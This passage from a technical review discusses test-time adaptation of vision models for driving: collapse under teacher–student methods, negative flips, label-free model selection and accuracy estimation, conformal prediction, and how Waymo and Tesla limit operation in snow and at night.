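Sójka and colleagues explain why an averaged teacher only delays collapse. At the usual rate of averaging, the source model's share of the teacher falls below 0.01% after 10,000 steps, leaving a teacher made almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes. They propose never updating the teacher, so that its errors no longer grow. The student can still improve because it has to reproduce the teacher's labels on differently altered images.

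They tried this with four teacher–student methods on long streams. The original methods finished at least one percentage point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 tests, compared with three for the versions with a frozen teacher. But a frozen teacher also limits a student that is performing well. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%.

### Comparison with the unadapted model

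The closest of these tests to driving uses CarlaTTA, a simulated set of street scenes in which conditions change gradually. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) also uses it, with five sequences, at least one of which changes the class proportions too. Sójka and colleagues tested a DeepLabv2 model on a drive from day into night, repeated 20 times. The unadapted model scored 58.4% mIoU, CoTTA 50.9% and CoTTA with a frozen teacher 60.8%. These results depend heavily on the learning rate, which a vehicle on the road would have to choose without labels. At a hundredth of the default rate, CoTTA scored 61.5% and the frozen-teacher version 61.7%. At ten times the default, they scored 33.9% and 54.3%.

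Resets also help some transformers. Press and colleagues give the following accuracies on CCC, in per cent, for three kinds.

| Model | Medium, unadapted | Medium, RDumb | Hard, unadapted | Hard, RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 42.0 | 50.2 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| MaxViT | 45.1 | 49.9 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Swin | 33.2 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 8.0 |

EATA, which had been stable with a ResNet-50, fell below the unadapted ViT at both levels. Sójka and colleagues reported results of similar size in 2026. On the repeated ImageNet-C stream, their best method raised a ViT's accuracy from 39.8% to 43.5% and a Swin's from 28.3% to 30.9%. They used test labels to choose the learning rates.

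On the ACDC sequence, Maharana and colleagues list 62.2% for Hybrid-TTA, a 2025 method, and 56.7% for the unadapted SegFormer. This gain of about 5 points is probably real, but small differences in their table are unreliable, since they list 59.3% for CoTTA and the original paper has 58.6%.

Current methods that stay close to the source weights therefore often beat the same model without adaptation, usually by a few points, though not on every stream. A better pretrained model can bring a much larger gain. Without adaptation, Rein-G scores 77.6% on ACDC, 21 points above the unadapted SegFormer, though in a different test set-up. Schneider and colleagues also found that recomputing the statistics no longer helped networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and slightly hurt the largest one.

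The benchmarks also differ from real driving. ACDC switches abruptly between conditions, as does the sequence of rainy, foggy and night scenes that *Continual Adaptation* (2025) uses for object detection. CarlaTTA changes gradually but is simulated, and CCC consists of artificially corrupted photographs of single objects. Maharana and colleagues note that methods can benefit from the fixed order of corruptions in the standard tests.

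### Safety tests of a model that changes

Safety testing before release examines one fixed set of weights. Once the model adapts, its weights depend on all the inputs the vehicle has received since. Two cars that leave the factory with identical software can respond differently to the same pedestrian after a month on different roads. To reproduce a crash, investigators need either the weights at the time of the crash or all the inputs that led to them.

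Adaptation can raise a model's average accuracy while causing it to fail on cases it used to get right. For example, a model might handle 9,000 of 10,000 test scenes correctly before release and 9,200 after adaptation, having corrected 500 old errors and made 300 new ones. Sójka and colleagues call these new errors negative flips. In most of their experiments, the share of negative flips kept rising under the original teacher–student methods but stayed level when the teacher was frozen. For CoTTA on the repeated ImageNet-C stream, the share rose even while accuracy remained far above that of the unadapted model.

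Engineers could test the update rule and the model together by running them on long streams. A short stream can miss a later failure, as ETA's results show. Sójka and colleagues also found that a slowly updated teacher beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C but fell far below it over 100. Regular resets make these tests more informative, because the model in service then never adapts for longer than the reset interval. The tests still cover only a sample of the possible streams. They may also miss deliberate attacks, such as the one Maharana and colleagues describe, in which someone designs inputs that corrupt the model and make it fail on later, ordinary inputs.

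Adapting to each input separately and then discarding the change prevents earlier inputs from affecting later predictions. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) calls this episodic adaptation. Apart from any randomness in the method, an image then gets the same prediction in use as in testing. However, episodic adaptation is slower. MEMO, one such method, took 508 seconds to process 10,000 images, compared with 3.4 seconds for the unadapted model.

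A manufacturer can also keep the model's weights fixed while cars are on the road, collect images of the new conditions, adapt the model offline and repeat the safety tests before releasing an update. Every car then runs a tested version, but the update arrives too late to help during the snowstorm that prompted it.

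## Judging an adapted model without target labels

An engineer who has adapted a model to fog needs to know whether it now works better in fog. Labelled foggy images would show this, but adaptation is meant for cases where there are none. Without target labels, even tuning is difficult. The KL method, for example, requires choosing β, the weight on alignment. The source loss is usually lowest with β near zero, because alignment restricts the encoder, while the alignment penalty always falls as β grows, so neither shows which β gives the lowest target loss.

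Many papers avoid this problem by using target labels to choose their settings. RLSbench was an exception and used only source data. In object detection, researchers usually pick the best model on the target's validation set or even its test set, according to *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2024).

### How much of the gain survives

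In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) trained ten adaptation methods with 100 random settings each and saved a million versions of the models. The table shows the target accuracy, in per cent, of the version chosen using target labels and of the version chosen using a label-free score. The DomainNet columns average 12 transfers between photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. The MNIST-M columns are for transfer from plain digits to digits on colour photographs. ATDOC trains on pseudo-labels, and MCC discourages predictions that spread probability across classes.

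| Method | DomainNet, target labels | DomainNet, label-free | MNIST-M, target labels | MNIST-M, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 50.3 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 56.2 | 50.3 | 71.6 | 57.6 |
| DANN | 57.2 | 50.3 | 92.2 | 57.6 |
| CDAN | 57.3 | 50.3 | 91.6 | 57.6 |
| ATDOC | 55.2 | 54.5 | 60.4 | 58.7 |
| MCC | 61.6 | 60.9 | 69.0 | 49.9 |

When models are selected without target labels, the three alignment methods lose all their gain. The best score for selecting them was source accuracy, which was highest on DomainNet for the unadapted model. MCC keeps almost all of its gain on DomainNet when models are selected with a score that clusters the features and measures how closely the clusters match the predicted classes. On MNIST-M, selecting with the same score gives models almost 8 points worse than source-only training. Even these results are slightly optimistic, because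 Musgrave and colleagues used target labels to decide which score suited each method.

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compared 15 scores for selecting models on 21 transfers. When target labels were used for selection, six adaptation methods averaged 69.9%, compared with 65.6% for source-only training. The adaptation methods averaged 66.3% with the best label-free score, which is also based on clusters, and 65.6% with source accuracy. Source-only training selected by source accuracy reached 63.5%, so adaptation still gained almost 3 points without target labels. The choice of score matters more than the choice of method, since the worst score lowered the average to 25.9%.

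Older methods that work on fixed features have the same difficulty. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tested 20 of them on images, text, tables and brain signals, and found that some lost up to 10% accuracy without target labels. They also measured each score's correlation with the true target accuracy, which was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for source accuracy with importance weights, and at most 0.06 for prediction entropy. Even with the two best scores, a model scoring near 1 could have a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

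Circular validation adapts a model from source to target and labels the target images with its predictions. It then adapts back from the pseudo-labeled images to the source and measures the share of original source labels it recovers. This can fail, as in the reversed-label example from the section on feature matching, where the mismatched encoder reverses every label when adapting to the target. If adapting back uses the same matching, it reverses the labels again, so the score is 100% while the target accuracy is zero.

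With test-time adaptation, the model can also collapse. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) tuned seven methods on five datasets. On corrupted photographs in 100 classes, the unadapted model scored 53.6%. Tent scored 60.2% when its settings were chosen using target labels, but 5.3% when they were chosen for the lowest entropy, because a collapsed model has very low entropy. Choosing settings by source accuracy gave 59.9%, but a vehicle may not carry the source data. Choosing them using labels for only 100 random target images gave 59.2%. Across all the datasets, they found that only strategies with some supervision, from a few target labels or from source data, worked consistently.

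No single score is best everywhere. For lidar, *SALUDA* (2023) reports that entropy led to better choices than source accuracy. For object detectors, Yu and colleagues combine two measures: how much the predicted boxes and classes change when the weights are slightly perturbed, and how close each class's features are across the domains. The combined score correlated well with true performance, including after a change of weather. But the class features come from the detector's own predictions, so a detector that consistently mislabels pedestrians in fog can still score well.

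### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Choosing between models requires only a ranking, while deciding whether to release one requires an estimate of its accuracy. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, meaning the average of its highest class probability over the target images. In the pedestrian example, the detector's confidence is 0.69 when the cue fires and 0.97 when it does not. In fog the cue fires in 18% of regions, so the average is

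0.18 × 0.69 + 0.82 × 0.97 = 0.92

This suggests that accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%. That would be correct under covariate shift, but in fog the true accuracy is 82%.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, needs only the order of the confidences to be informative. It works as follows:

1. Measure the model's error rate on held-out source images.
2. Find the threshold that leaves the same share of those images below it. If the model gets 10% wrong, the threshold is the confidence that 10% of the images fall short of.
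3. Report the share of target images above the threshold as the estimated target accuracy.

If 23% of the target images fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 77%. ATC assumes that the threshold also matches the error rate in the target. On newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. When the target contained new kinds of a familiar class, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog, ATC was off by 7 to 18 points.

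Garg and colleagues also show that, in a simple model, ATC overestimates accuracy if the values of the informative feature shrink towards the decision boundary. Fog has a similar effect when it reduces contrast. If ties are counted in proportion, ATC with the binary cue estimates an accuracy of 93% in fog, which is even further from the truth than average confidence.

Adaptation can make these estimates worse. Tent and self-training directly raise confidence on target images, so more images pass a threshold set on the source, even if the predictions have not improved. A collapsed model can reach an average confidence of 100%.

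Newer methods use outside information. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) links overestimation to the gap between the predicted and true class proportions, and compares the detector's outputs with the class proportions in its training data instead of the true ones. This kind of comparison can make a harmless change in proportions look like a loss of accuracy. The pedestrian detector's average predicted probability is 20% in the source, 15% in fog and 12% on the suburban road, so the suburban road looks worse than fog, although the detector is still 90% accurate there.

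*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the model's predictions with those of a large pretrained model and uses the result in place of true labels. This helps if the two models make different mistakes. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate confidence separately for each class, which gives estimates for single classes and even pixels. Class-level estimates are useful in driving, where a high average can hide poor performance on pedestrians.

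### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another approach compares the predictions of several networks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often each pair of networks predicts the same class on source images and on target images. For many shifts, the pairs lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, and it stretches the scale near 0 and 1. When the fit is good, the networks' accuracies follow nearly the same line, so one can estimate a and b from unlabelled images and use them to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. For small photographs with artificial fog, a was 0.870 and b was −0.239. A model with 95% source accuracy has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which corresponds to a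 target accuracy of 88%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87%.

The table shows the average error of each estimate in percentage points. The agreement column uses a refined version of the estimate that also accounts for how much each model agrees with the others.

| Target images | Average confidence | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial fog | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Artificial snow | 5.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
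| Satellite images | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Cancer tissue | 13.3 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 4.5 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

The method can be checked without labels by seeing whether the agreements lie on a line. The line explained at least 97% of the variation for the first three datasets, but only 23% for cancer tissue and 42% for wildlife cameras, where the estimates were poor. The method doesn't need many separate networks, since Baek and colleagues got good estimates from versions saved during a single training run.

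Under concept shift, both the estimate and the check fail. Suppose 3% of regions contain a person on a scooter, whom annotators count as a pedestrian only in the target. A model that follows the source rule loses 3 points of accuracy. But the images are the same in both domains, so all confidences and agreements are too. The agreements therefore lie exactly on the line a = 1, b = 0, and the estimated loss is zero. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar example in which the inputs stay the same but the target labels contain random errors.

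The agreement method can also give misleading results in fog if all the networks rely on the same evidence. Networks that all rely on the pedestrian cue agree on every region, no matter how many pedestrians the fog hides.

### Detecting a shift does not measure its harm

A test for a change in p(x) does not estimate the adapted model's accuracy. One common test trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then checks it on held-out examples, half from each domain. If the classifier is right significantly more than half the time, p(x) has changed. With 1,000 held-out examples, a score above about 53% is significant at the usual 5% level.

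Such a test can detect a shift that barely affects accuracy. Suppose the cue fires in 27% of regions instead of 26%, with p(y|x) unchanged. In a sample of 100,000 independent regions, the difference is about seven standard errors, so the test would almost certainly detect it. But the detector's error rate rises only from 10% to 10.3%. A new camera with a slightly different colour balance could make the domains perfectly separable without affecting any prediction.

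The test can also miss a serious loss of accuracy. In the earlier rain example, missed pedestrians and false alarms cancel out, so the cue still fires in 26% of regions. The detector's error rate rises from 10% to 26%, but no test on the cue can detect the change. A test on whole images probably would, since rain is visible in them. In the scooter example, the images are the same, so no test on the inputs could detect the change.

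### Prediction sets

A model can also express uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled examples to determine how large these sets should be. It gives each example a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the true label. To cover the true label 95% of the time, it finds the threshold q such that 95% of the scores are at most q, with a small correction for the sample size. The set for a new image contains every label whose score is at most q. If new images come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time on average, however poor the model is.

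Under covariate shift, importance weights can restore this guarantee. Each held-out source example i counts in proportion to its weight, and the new image x takes a share of its own:

share of example i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

The new image's share of the weight is w(x) divided by the same total, and the method assigns this share to an infinite score. If the share exceeds 5%, the set contains every label. With 1,000 source examples of average weight 1, this happens when w(x) is above about 53. If the estimated weight is accurate, an image unlike anything in the source therefore gets an uninformative set instead of a confident wrong answer.

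The guarantee requires exact weights, overlap and an unchanged p(y|x). In the pedestrian example, the weighted 95% sets contain both labels when the cue fires and only "no pedestrian" when it does not. Under covariate shift, they cover the true label 98% of the time. In fog, they miss half of all pedestrians and cover the true label only 90% of the time, because 10% of regions contain a pedestrian without the cue. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all classes. If 5% of regions contain a pedestrian, sets that contain only "no pedestrian" still have 95% coverage.

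Guaranteeing coverage for each class requires more information. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that a labelled target sample is enough, but that source labels and unlabelled target inputs are not if the joint distribution can change freely. For K classes and a tolerance of ε, the number of target labels needed grows in proportion to K log K/ε², so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels.

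### A small labelled sample

Suppose an engineer labels 200 randomly chosen target images and the model gets 180 of them right. The estimated accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which gives about 90% plus or minus 4 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 1 point would take about 3,500 labeled images. On artificial fog and snow, agreement and ATC had average errors of less than 2 points without target labels, so they can match or beat the sample's precision. But the sample's margin of error is valid whatever the shift, including under concept shift and in dense fog, and even when the adapted model's confidence is inflated.

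The images must be independent and representative of the conditions in which the model will be used. Two hundred consecutive video frames may contain little more information than a few separate images. A random sample may also include too few examples of rare classes to measure performance on them precisely. If ten of 200 image regions contain a pedestrian and the detector finds nine, its true recall could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%. The engineer can label extra examples of pedestrians, but has to find them without relying on the detector, because it would miss the hardest ones.

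Comparing two models on the same images makes good use of the labels. Suppose the adapted and source-only models disagree on 20 of the 200 images, with the adapted model right on 15 of them and the source-only model right on the other five. The adapted model's gain in accuracy is 5 percentage points, plus or minus 4.3. But the final estimate of a model's accuracy should come from images that weren't used to choose it. If 20 models all had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 94% on 200 images by luck.

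*Tune it the Right Way* (2021) suggests using a small set of target labels for tuning when a method is promising but no label-free score works for it. The time this takes depends on the task. Labelling every pixel took 3.3 hours per image for ACDC, so 200 images would take 660 hours at that rate. Checking whether a detector found the pedestrians in an image is much quicker.

However, a small sample cannot establish that dangerous failures are rare. If a model makes no dangerous errors on 200 images, its true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would be far too high for a vehicle that processes many images every second.

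### What operators do

Companies that run driverless cars have to gather much more evidence. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes its preparation for winter service. Its vehicles had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The company distinguishes conditions such as light dustings, slush, icy patches and whiteouts, which matters because a system that drives well in one may not drive well in another. It tests the system on public roads, closed courses and in simulation, where engineers can repeat rare events such as the 2025 snowfall in New Orleans.

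Waymo says that, after validation, it sets rules for when its cars operate in local conditions. It says the cars also carry radar and lidar, and that their software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road surface and adjusts speed and braking. Waymo's account doesn't include error rates for each condition, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

Tesla limits the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. The service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025, and Tesla later moved closing time to 10 p.m., according to Potter in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. On 3 October 2026, chief executive Elon Musk announced an extension to 11 p.m. He said the main remaining problem was how to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. For a camera-only system, this is the loss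 of contrast described earlier.

In *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*, Tangermann (2026) doubts that visibility explains the closing time. The sun set soon after 7 p.m. in Austin that week, so it was no darker at 11 than at 10. He argues that lidar and radar would detect a kitten of any colour, but notes that Waymo has also had problems with stray cats.

A closing time is at best a rough substitute for a visibility limit. It rules out well-lit streets at midnight but allows unlit ones at 9 p.m., and it does nothing about morning fog. A visibility limit would be more precise, but the vehicle would have to recognise when it cannot see well enough, an ability NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's FSD.
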